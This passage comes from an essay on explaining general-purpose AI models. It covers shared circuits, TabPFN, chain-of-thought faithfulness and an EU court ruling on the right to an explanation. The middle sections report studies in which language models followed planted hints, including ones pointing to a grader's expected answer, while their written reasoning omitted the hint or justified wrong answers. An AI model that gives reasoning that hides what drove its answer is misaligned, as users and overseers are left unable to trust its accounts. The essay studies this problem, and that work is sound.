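| Ratio of "good" to "bad" | 2 | 2 |

In a made-up example, the word "superb" makes a model more likely to give a verdict of either kind, without affecting which one it gives. The word then seems important if we explain the probability of "good", but has no importance if we explain the ratio of the two verdicts' probabilities.

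We also have to decide whether the words of the template are features. Suppose the model gives the right answer only if it has both the review and the question. This has the same form as the stricter lender's rule, so the review and the question each get a Shapley value of 1/2. If we keep the question fixed and remove only the review, the review gets a value of 1. The first result explains the response to the entire prompt, and the second explains the verdict given that the question was asked. This choice doesn't arise with the trained classifier, because training built the question into its weights.

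### One model or many

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* discusses whether a general-purpose model is better understood as one model or as many. If it is one model, it handles different tasks with a common set of mechanisms, and researchers can identify each mechanism once. For example, someone who understood how GPT-3 adds numbers could check whether it uses the same mechanism in word problems and, if so, would understand part of how it solves them. If it is many models, each task has its own mechanisms, and explaining how the model does one task is little help in explaining how it does the next. According to the paper, GPT-3's parameters for arithmetic are unlikely to have much to do with those for translating English into French. The paper treats the two views as ends of a spectrum and leaves open where models lie on it.

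The report also describes how people who learn from an explanation that horizontal lines mattered for one handwritten 7 easily conclude that they matter for all sevens. Generalising from one case is even riskier with a general-purpose model, because its next input may belong to a different task.

### The same sum in different forms

Arithmetic is a convenient test because the same sum can appear in many forms. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability papers, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route estimates the sum's approximate size while another computes its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. The second route includes a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

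That feature was also active in texts that contained no written sum, including a table of astronomical observations, a column of business costs and a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence for the one-model view, because an explanation found in plain arithmetic correctly predicted the effect of an intervention in a citation.

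de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, found much less sharing. They gave 13 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, the same additions and subtractions in digits and in words. For each format they identified the 1% of units that contributed most to the answer, and compared them with the units for digits:

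| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Overlap is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.145 means they share about a quarter of their units, whereas two random selections would share about 1%. The models evidently reused part of their circuit for digits, and those that reused more of it did better in English and Spanish, but the link was not statistically significant for Italian.

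The overlap also helped to predict individual answers. The model almost always got problems written in words wrong when the circuit for digits contributed little, and was more likely, though not certain, to get them right when it contributed a lot. An explanation of how a model adds digits may therefore apply to only some problems written in words, and researchers can tell which by measuring the circuit's contribution. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why this works.

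*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares sums written as symbols, as code and as word problems. It finds that all three formats share a small core of highly ranked neurons, while neurons lower in the ranking are increasingly specific to one format.

### Where one task ends and another begins

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, varied the task as well as the form. They gave five models expressions such as 2 * 1 + 3. Calculating the answer involved similar circuits whether the expression was written in digits or in words. Spelling out an expression in words, without calculating it, involved a different circuit.

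They also tested whether a circuit found for one task could support another. They ran the model on a prompt for task A, kept the connections in task B's circuit as they were, and replaced the signals on all other connections with signals from an altered prompt that has a different answer. If m measures the model's preference for the right answer, the score is

(m with only B's circuit intact − m on the altered prompt) / (m on the original prompt − m on the altered prompt)

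Suppose m is 4 on the original prompt, −4 on the altered one and 2 with only B's circuit intact. The score is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8, so B's circuit preserves three quarters of the behaviour. By this measure, the circuits for arithmetic and for language were largely separate, even for two tasks with a similar structure, finding the first operation to carry out in a formula and finding the innermost phrase of a sentence. One "model" seems to handle arithmetic across several wordings, and another seems to handle grammar.

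Researchers also find more sharing between tasks when they compare large parts of a model than when they compare single neurons. Li and Subramani removed the circuits for six tasks in turn. When the parts were whole MLP blocks and attention heads (units of an attention layer that each move information between tokens in their own way), removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy on a task almost as much as removing its own. With one search method, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points. When the parts were single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points.

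Overlap between circuits can also be uninformative. In a Llama model with three billion parameters, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do general work that every task needs. Listing them would not explain how the model performs any particular task. The *Polymer* experiment is more convincing because the feature had the same specific effect in both settings.

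### Features shared between languages

The evidence for sharing is stronger across languages. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku paragraphs in English, French and Chinese and, for each pair of languages, counted the features active for both versions of a text. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were shared much more. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in this model as in a smaller one. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and also found highly similar features across languages, followed by language-specific decoding.

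An explanation of how Claude finds an antonym in English should therefore partly apply to French, though less well to the steps that produce the final word. The shared features also connect more directly to English words than to words in other languages. The amount of sharing depends on the model and the task, as the poor results for Italian arithmetic show.

### Rewording the prompt

Rewording a prompt can have a large effect even within one language. Yang and colleagues found that the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model at naming antonyms varied up to fourfold between prompts. They compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that only give examples of it, and looked for attention heads whose outputs correspond to words that describe the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. On average, 73% of these heads were the same for both kinds of prompt.

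Prompts that led to wrong answers activated the heads less strongly. When the researchers copied in the heads' average activity from successful prompts and amplified it, some of the failed prompts began to work. This suggests that rewording often changes how strongly a model engages a mechanism rather than which one it uses. But earlier research on "function vectors", another internal representation of a task, had found mostly different heads for instructions and for examples. The two results are compatible because the two groups of researchers defined the relevant heads differently. Whether a mechanism appears to survive rewording can therefore depend on which definition is used.

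A shared head can have different roles in different tasks. One of the heads promotes words such as "cities" when the task is to name a capital, and words such as "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) studied such changes in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* by giving models statements about which of three points were connected. They kept the facts the same but asked either whether there was a path from A through B to C or whether A was directly connected to C. In a small Falcon model, changing the instruction more than doubled one head's influence on a later head, from 0.011 to 0.024.

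They then left the instruction unchanged and edited the activations of two larger models so that each model read a different fact from the one requested. The same heads began to respond to the other fact. They also predicted how a later head would react to an earlier one, using either a map made for the current task or an average over both tasks. The task-specific map reduced the error by 53.6% in Gemma-2-9B but by only 5.0% in Qwen3-14B. In Gemma at least, describing a head without reference to its task would be a poor guide to what the head does.

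*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies the tendency of language models to reuse material from the prompt. Searches on different kinds of question found different sets of heads, but the sets contained a common core that worked for all of them. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites an experiment in which a well-known circuit survived rewording but gained extra connections, and warns against assuming that a circuit will or won't carry over to a new setting. The evidence as a whole supports this caution, because models share mechanisms across some tasks and wordings, but nobody can yet predict which.

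### When the training table is part of the input

General-purpose models for tables separate model and task especially clearly. A lender ordinarily trains a model on old files, which shape the model's weights. TabPFN is a transformer trained once, on artificial tables. A lender gives it the old files and a new application together, and it predicts the outcome without further training. If x is the new application and D is the table of old files, the prediction is h(x, D) instead of h(x).

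A feature's importance then depends on both the model and the table it is given. Suppose TabPFN learns perfectly from any table, and that repayment depends only on income in one table and only on savings in another. For an applicant whose income and savings are both 1, compared with a baseline where both are 0, income gets a score of 1 with the first table and 0 with the second, even though the applicant and the model's weights are the same.

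We can also remove income in two ways. Changing the entry in the new application while keeping the table the same shows how this prediction responds to the applicant's income. Deleting the income column from both the table and the application shows how much the column adds to what TabPFN can learn. If income and savings always match in the old files, deleting the income column makes no difference, because the savings column contains the same information. Changing only the applicant's income, however, creates a combination of income and savings that does not appear in the table.

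An ordinary model has to be retrained when a column is deleted, but TabPFN only has to be run again. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (2024) uses this to estimate Shapley values without the usual approximations to retraining, and to make it practical to test the effect of leaving out each column. A lender could likewise test the influence of an old file by deleting its row and running the model again, though this would not show how the artificial tables used in training affected the result.

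*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) gave TabPFN artificial data with two informative columns and several random ones, and the SHAP values of the random columns were negligible, as they should be. This is an easy case, and columns correlated with the informative ones would be a harder test.

Other researchers have built general-purpose models that produce the explanations themselves. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) introduces ShapPFN, which outputs Shapley values along with its predictions. These Shapley values closely match those of Kernel SHAP (R² = 0.963, where 1 is a perfect match) and take 0.06 seconds to compute instead of 610. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance without access to the model it is explaining. Such an estimate can reflect patterns in the data, but like conditional Shapley values, it cannot show which of two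 identical columns a model uses.

### Are the barriers intrinsic?

*Intrinsic Barriers to Explaining Deep Foundation Models* (Tan and Liu, 2025) gives three arguments that these difficulties are permanent. It contains no experiments.

One objection to explaining general-purpose models is their scale. Explanations are usually far smaller than the models they describe, and Tan and Liu doubt that something so small can faithfully represent billions or trillions of parameters. Using a larger model as the explainer only creates another model that needs explaining. This objection is strong against a short account of everything a model does, but much weaker against an account of one behaviour, such as how a small circuit of neurons matches verbs to subjects. A counterfactual about one prompt is also as easy to check in a large model as in a small one. Scale doesn't always make a model less unified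 either, since the larger Claude model shared more of its features between languages than the smaller one.

Another argument, from Tan and Liu, is that methods such as SHAP return one fixed explanation for unstable behaviour. Small changes in wording can change a model's output, and a model that has learned "A is B" may fail to infer "B is A". But researchers can compute explanations for many wordings and report how much they vary. They can also explain the instability itself, as Yang and colleagues partly did when they repaired failed prompts by amplifying certain attention heads.

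The third argument is that nobody can trace a behaviour back to training data, because examples interact and their order matters. Tan and Liu describe a full calculation as "bordering on the theoretical impossibility". But the MAGIC method accounts for this order and closely predicted the results of retraining a fine-tuned language model, which is evidence against the claim that tracing is impossible in principle. Nobody has done the same for the pretraining of a leading model, so the practical difficulty remains.

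These arguments do not prove that the barriers are intrinsic. All three also apply to large task-specific networks, which are deep, non-linear and trained on a great deal of data. A general-purpose model differs in having no fixed list of tasks. This supports the conclusion that no finite collection of explanations can cover everything the model might do, which is narrower than the conclusion Tan and Liu draw. They sensibly recommend relying more on extensive testing, but tests have the same limitation. A model that passes a test on sums written in digits may fail when the sums are written in words.

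### Restoring the link

The easiest remedy is to keep the prompt fixed. A company that classifies reviews can settle on one version of the model, one template and one pair of answer words. It then has a function from reviews to a single score, other reviews in the same template as a natural baseline, and labelled reviews for measuring accuracy. All the earlier methods apply to this function as they would to a trained classifier. The explanation no longer applies once someone edits the template, so the company should also try several wordings. If the explanation's score for the word "superb" stays between 0.3 and 0.5 across wordings, it probably reflects how the model processes the review. A range from −0.2 to 0.6 would mean that the score depends mostly on how the prompt is worded.

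Fine-tuning on labelled examples builds the task into the model's weights. *Foundational values for foundation models* (Baxter and Germani, 2026) describes adaptation in medical imaging as a continuum. At one end, researchers use a general-purpose model almost unchanged, and at the other, they retrain so much of it that little of the original remains. A lightly adapted model still has many neurons that are active but contribute nothing meaningful to the new task, which complicates any explanation of its internals.

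Findings about a model's internals can sometimes survive the move from one model to another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, took a direction that separates positive from negative reviews in one model's activations and used a linear map to carry it into another model. The result depended on the text they used to fit the map:

| Text used to fit the map | Accuracy on reviews |
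|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and unlabelled reviews | 89.6% |
| None (the second model's own direction) | 89.5% |

They did the same with a direction that indicates whether an answer is correct. On a set of science questions, a map fitted to ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the accuracy gain from the second model's own direction. Those ordinary questions included 600 from the same collection, but without the candidate answers that the direction evaluates. Adding candidate answers raised the recovery to 88%. With suitable text, the directions also carried over between base models and models trained to follow instructions, recovering 61–101% of the effect. A researcher can therefore reuse a finding after fine-tuning, but needs to fit the map and test the transferred direction on the kind of text the new model will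 handle.

A company can also *distil* the general-purpose model by training a small model to reproduce its outputs on one task. Baxter and Germani argue that smaller models made for one purpose are easier to explain, easier for doctors to trust, and more useful to scientists who want to learn about a disease. Training such a model from scratch takes more labelled data, but distillation can reduce the amount needed because the large model supplies labels. An explanation of the small model explains the company's decisions only if the small model makes them. If the large model still makes them, the small one is only an imitation, and Rudin's objection to imitations applies.

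The remaining option for researchers who want to explain the general-purpose model itself is to test each explanation on tasks that weren't used to find it. If they claim to have found a model's mechanism for addition, they should predict how altering it will affect the model's handling of tables, citations and word problems. They should also test unrelated tasks such as verb agreement, because altering Li and Subramani's coarse circuits damaged performance on other tasks about as much as on the tasks the circuits were found for.

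## Explanations written by language models

A language model that judges loan applications can also explain its decisions in writing. If it approves the applicant at (1,1) and a user asks why, it might reply that her income was high. Getting this explanation requires no baseline and no access to the weights. But the reply is only more text generated by the model, so it needs testing like any other explanation.

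### What ties the words to the computation

A reason that a model writes after its answer cannot have helped to produce that answer. When writing the reason, the model could in principle draw on the activations it computed for the earlier text, but ordinary training doesn't reward it for doing so. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that this description leaves out the remembered patterns the model also used.

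A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It can affect the answer because it becomes part of the input for every later token, but the answer doesn't necessarily depend on it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that people judge a chain of thought by its answer, and that a model can reach the answer without following the reasoning it wrote down.

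A language model can also explain another model. Its explanation depends on the evidence it has, such as the other model's outputs and SHAP values, or the results of experiments on that model. Without such evidence, the explanation is a guess based on general knowledge.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the right answer always had the same letter. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' written reasoning justified the wrong answers and never mentioned the order of the options. According to the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, this shows that a question can affect the answer without going through the written reasoning.

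Later studies tested reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in about 25% of cases where it followed one, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Chua and Evans reported 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested. A language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the models' size. A second procedure searched for keywords and sent only the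 unclear cases to a panel of language models:

| Hint | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
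| Somebody took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint is probably large because the reasoning can mention a professor without stating that the answer depends on one. In this study DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the 2025 figure of 39%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single percentage without the wording of the hint and the judge's instructions.

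Some of the cases may also be due to chance. A model that chose at random among four options would count as influenced in 3 of every 16 runs. These models were far better than random, but chance can still produce such cases on questions where their answers vary between runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests should allow for this variation instead of relying on single runs.

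Users often see only the final answer. Young used a rough keyword count and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Training can make a model's written reasoning more or less faithful to how it reaches its answers. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning made a model follow wrong hints more often, but it still rarely mentioned them. Four changes to the training made the model mention the hints more often and made its answers depend more on its written reasoning.

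Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They generated many texts per question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. With the professor hint and 16 texts, one small model did so in close to 90% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that mentioned the hint in a tenth of its texts, independently each time, would reach 81% by the same count, and a user normally reads only one text.

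### Editing the reasoning

Another test is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and the answer often stayed the same. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still answered that √144 is 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was deleted from its reasoning.

As with occlusion, an unchanged answer shows that the model didn't need the step, but the model may still have used it. A changed answer is also ambiguous because, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, the edited reasoning may be an off-distribution input.

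Zaman and Srivastava swapped reasoning texts instead. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given question x and reasoning c. If xₕ is the question with the hint and cₕ is the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it, then

direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.1 when it sees neither the hint nor the reasoning that the hint produced, 0.3 when it sees only the hint, and 0.5 when it sees only that reasoning. The hint's direct effect is then 0.2, and its indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 0.4. With the professor hint, three small models showed a significant indirect effect on every dataset, even though their reasoning did not mention the hint. The language model that checked for mentions was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%.

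These texts evidently influenced the model's answer, but they may not reveal why the model gave it. A loan officer might write a glowing report about a friend's application, leave out the friendship, and then approve the loan on the strength of the report. The report contributed to the approval, but its readers would not learn that the friendship was the reason.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoided edited text altogether. They stopped a model's reasoning after each step, let the model continue 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of step a after the text s is

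A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the probability of reaching that answer from s, and Q(s, a) is the probability once a has been added. In one geometry problem, two steps both began by suspecting an error. One left the probability unchanged, while the other uncovered a wrong sign and raised it from about 52% to 94%.

Other language models struggled to identify the important steps from the text. Even after special training, they remained far from the best achievable accuracy on reasoning that ended in a right answer. Harder problems contained more important steps. However, a step that the model nearly always writes next scores about 0 even if the answer depends on it, because V(s) already takes that step into account.

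### Predicting the model's other answers

Researchers can also test an explanation by checking whether it helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A predictor sees a question and the model's answer, then guesses the model's answer to a related question, first without the explanation and then with it.

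Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

One study tested whether the explanations of 18 language models helped five other language models predict those models' answers. It used 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly drawn from records such as those of heart patients, and the two records in a pair differed in at most two features. The gain was the rise in prediction accuracy divided by the error rate without explanations, so a rise from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 36.5%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also reports positive results.

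Much of this help does not require self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, to between 28% and 33%. The difference appeared in all five families of models, so a model's explanations of its own answers do seem slightly more helpful than those by another model.

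Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave as its reason the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, GPT-5.2 had the car swerve into the men.

Success on this test is evidence about a model's behaviour, which is often what users care about, but it doesn't establish how the model computes. Claude's explanation that it carries digits would help a reader predict its answers to other sums, yet it misdescribes how Claude adds. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) checked models' explanations against their later answers and found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

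### When one model explains another

A language model that explains another model can run experiments on it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an agent that looks for odd behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs to a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The explanation that the input names caused the error rests on that experiment and doesn't depend on how well the agent writes.

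Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether a language model could predict the effects of such edits without running them. They gave it three tools that read the target model's activations, including sparse autoencoders and a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes activations in words. None of the tools made its predictions better than reading the transcript alone. The descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but for edits that mattered, they described one as the cause of the other only 0.6% of the time. This fits the objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that researchers evaluate these descriptions by how well the activations can be rebuilt from them, and that passing this test does not make a description an explanation.

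Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, added a checking step to an agent that explains models that play Crafter, a survival game. They had trained one model to seek diamonds, another to hoard items and a third to avoid attacking monsters. The agent drafts an explanation using tools such as SHAP, then splits the draft into separate claims. To test a doubtful claim, it edits the game state and runs the model. For example, it can test the claim that nearby iron led the model to make a pickaxe by removing the iron and checking whether the action changes. It keeps claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and omits or hedges the rest.

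To score an explanation, another language model derives five predictions from it, each consisting of an edited state and the action the explanation implies. The score is the share of predictions that match what the game-playing model actually does. There were 41 scenarios:

| Kind of question | Scenarios | Example | Without checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 10 | Why make a pickaxe and not a sword? | 0.13 | 0.54 |
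| What if | 11 | Would knowing where a diamond is change the plan? | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual | 10 | When will the model sleep? | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Plan | 10 | What will the model do next? | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Average | 41 | | 0.17 | 0.46 |

The best competing method, a dashboard of raw tool outputs, averaged 0.20. Asking the agent only to reconsider its draft gave 0.18, so the improvement did not come from rewriting. Fluency was close to perfect with and without checking, so a user could not have used it to spot the weaker explanations.

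Kim and colleagues warn that 0.46 is not the share of true statements in an explanation. Each explanation is scored on tests generated from it, so one that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests than one that describes a broad strategy. They recommend using the score to compare methods under the same evaluator and reading it alongside their separate rating of how informative the explanations are. The method also has an advantage in this comparison because it checks claims with the same kind of experiment used for scoring. No people took part, so it is unknown whether the explanations improve human understanding.

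The game matters because general knowledge is a poor guide to how these particular models play. On familiar tables about diabetes, credit and reoffending, a language model with no explanation tools scored 0.74, slightly above the checking method's 0.70 (chance was 0.5). It could presumably guess, for example, that high glucose counts towards a prediction of diabetes. Mayne and colleagues correct for such guesses by subtracting what the predictor already gets right without the explanation.

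### When written reasoning is needed

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought explains an answer only if causal tests support it. They say the steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, and the steps must include every important cause. They also ask that the reasoning be sound, though they concede that a model can accurately report bad reasoning. They doubt that current models meet these standards reliably, because a transformer computes along many paths in parallel, while a text presents a single sequence of steps. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and estimate that 21.7% treat it as a true account of the model's computation.

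METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a more favourable view of written reasoning in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It regards the reasoning as a scratchpad, which should be most informative when the model needs it. To test this, METR gave models clues to mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to work out. A model that then got the problem right had presumably used the clue.

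METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning. It found only three in which the reasoning plausibly omitted both the main steps and any mention of the clue. Models often failed to mention simple clues, and the three clues that METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests, including the professor's opinion, were all simple. The fact that models rarely acknowledge such clues is therefore poor evidence about reasoning on hard problems.

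METR's standard is looser than that of Barez and colleagues. In METR's own example, a text would pass if it showed how the model used the clue's arithmetic to calculate the answer but falsely attributed the numbers to a dream. METR also used an unusual prompt to make models rely on the clues, so the rate in ordinary use could differ.

The two positions are compatible, since Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning may be part of the computation on difficult tasks. Its role depends on whether the model could have produced the answer without it. Du and colleagues' results support this, with fewer consequential steps on easier problems. For a long proof, the written steps are probably a useful, if partial, record. For a judgement that the model can make at once, they may have had no role, and a user should ask for an experiment, such as changing the income and running the application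 again.

Language models can make a growing range of judgements without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about three minutes, and that this task length doubles roughly every year. By comparison, a person can apply a two-condition loan rule in a few seconds.

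## What makes an explanation meaningful

Even when an experiment has shown that an explanation is true of a model, the explanation may not be useful to the person who asked for it. A refused loan applicant wants to know where her application fell short, while an economist studying the same model wants to know why people fail to repay. Faithfulness means only that the explanation is true of the model. The applicant also needs it to address her question and circumstances, and the economist needs it to reflect how repayment works in the world.

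### Why this and not that

The computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and found that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter build on his review in *Explaining Explanations in AI*.

*Contrastive* means that people usually ask why something happened instead of something else, usually something they had expected. Suppose the two-condition loan rule refuses an applicant at (0,0). If she asks why her neighbour at (1,0) got a loan and she didn't, the answer is her income. If she asks the same about her cousin at (0,1), the answer is her savings. The baseline of a Shapley value sets the same kind of comparison. With the neighbour as the baseline, income gets −1 and savings get 0. With the cousin, income gets 0 and savings get −1. Whoever sets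 the baseline therefore chooses the comparison, which may not be the one the applicant has in mind.

*Selective* means that people expect one or two causes, not all of them. A good explainer leaves out what the listener already knows, so the feature with the highest score may be the wrong one to mention. Someone who has had a low income for years learns little from hearing that income mattered most. She might learn more from the fourth-ranked feature, such as an old debt that she has repaid but the lender still counts. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, describe abductive explanations, which use logic to select a minimal set of features that is enough for the output. For the applicant at (1,1), "high income" and "high savings" each qualify, and logic can't determine which she would want to hear.

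*Social* means that an explanation is part of an exchange. The explainer fits it to what the listener believes and can follow, and the listener asks again if something is unclear. A chatbot can support this kind of exchange in a way that a printed list of scores can't, though its answers still need testing against the model.

These findings describe the explanations people give and prefer, so they bear more on plausibility than on faithfulness. Selecting which reasons to give also confers power, and *Explaining Explanations in AI* warns that a company could choose the reason least likely to make someone challenge a decision. Not all philosophers accept that every causal explanation is contrastive. Still, the findings show why a complete and accurate list of scores can leave an applicant's question unanswered.

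### Simplified models and understanding

Mittelstadt and his colleagues argue that most explainability methods produce simplified models of a complicated model rather than everyday explanations. Newton's physics is likewise a simplified model of the physical world, and engineers use it safely because they know where it becomes inaccurate. They know, for example, that satellite navigation has to correct for relativity. An applicant who receives a set of LIME slopes doesn't know the range where they hold, so she may apply them to changes far outside it.

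In an example from *Explaining Explanations in AI*, you believe that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. If you learn that it has three wings, you will probably conclude that it lost one. If it has two, it may be a fly. You would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. No single weight for "number of wings" can describe how your belief responds, because the effect depends on the size of the change and on the number of legs. The paper therefore calls simplified models a "do it yourself kit". A trained person can use one to work out answers to what-if questions, but most people would rather be given the answer.

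Philosophers have traditionally required a scientific explanation to be true. Páez doubts that anyone can meet this requirement for a deep network's individual decisions, so he proposes that researchers aim for understanding instead. Scientists understand gases partly by imagining molecules as tiny billiard balls, even though this picture is false. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods", and Páez thinks that a simplified model of a network can help people understand it in the same way.

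Under this proposal, whether an explanation is meaningful depends partly on who receives it. A physics student can be expected to become an expert eventually, but a parole officer will never become a computer scientist, so an explanation that helps one user may be useless to another. Páez also separates understanding from trust. Two doctors may understand a reliable diagnostic model equally well and still differ over whether to act on its output, because they have different goals and tolerate different amounts of risk.

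If explanations aim for understanding, researchers can test them, for example by asking people to predict what the model will do next. A false explanation can still help people understand, but only if the falsehood doesn't interfere with what they need the explanation for. Treating molecules as billiard balls works for calculating the pressure in a tyre. But a loan applicant who wants to challenge a refusal can't use a false account of the lender's reasons, and European law doesn't let the lender give her one.

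### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Scholars long disagreed over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does.

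A mobile phone company refused a woman, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, but the company said that a trade secret exempted it from disclosing more. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score indicating very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

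An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, so CK went to court again. This time the court appointed an expert, who said that CK needed at least the following:

- the personal data that the company had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the formula gave her for each factor
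- the intervals within which different data received the same value

So that CK could check this information, the company would also have to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this.

The Court of Justice answered that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court derived these standards from the purpose of the right, which is to let people state their view of a decision and contest it. They cannot do that effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

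If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't exempt trade secrets as a rule, as Austrian law did.

The ruling thus combines two standards that researchers usually study separately. The phrase "actually applied" requires faithfulness, so a company can't satisfy it with a convincing story that a language model wrote afterwards. The second standard, that an explanation be easy to understand, depends on the people who read it, so tests on the model alone can't show that it has been met.

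### Varying the data

The Court also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient for the company to say to what extent a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court left the decision to national judges and did not approve such explanations in general.

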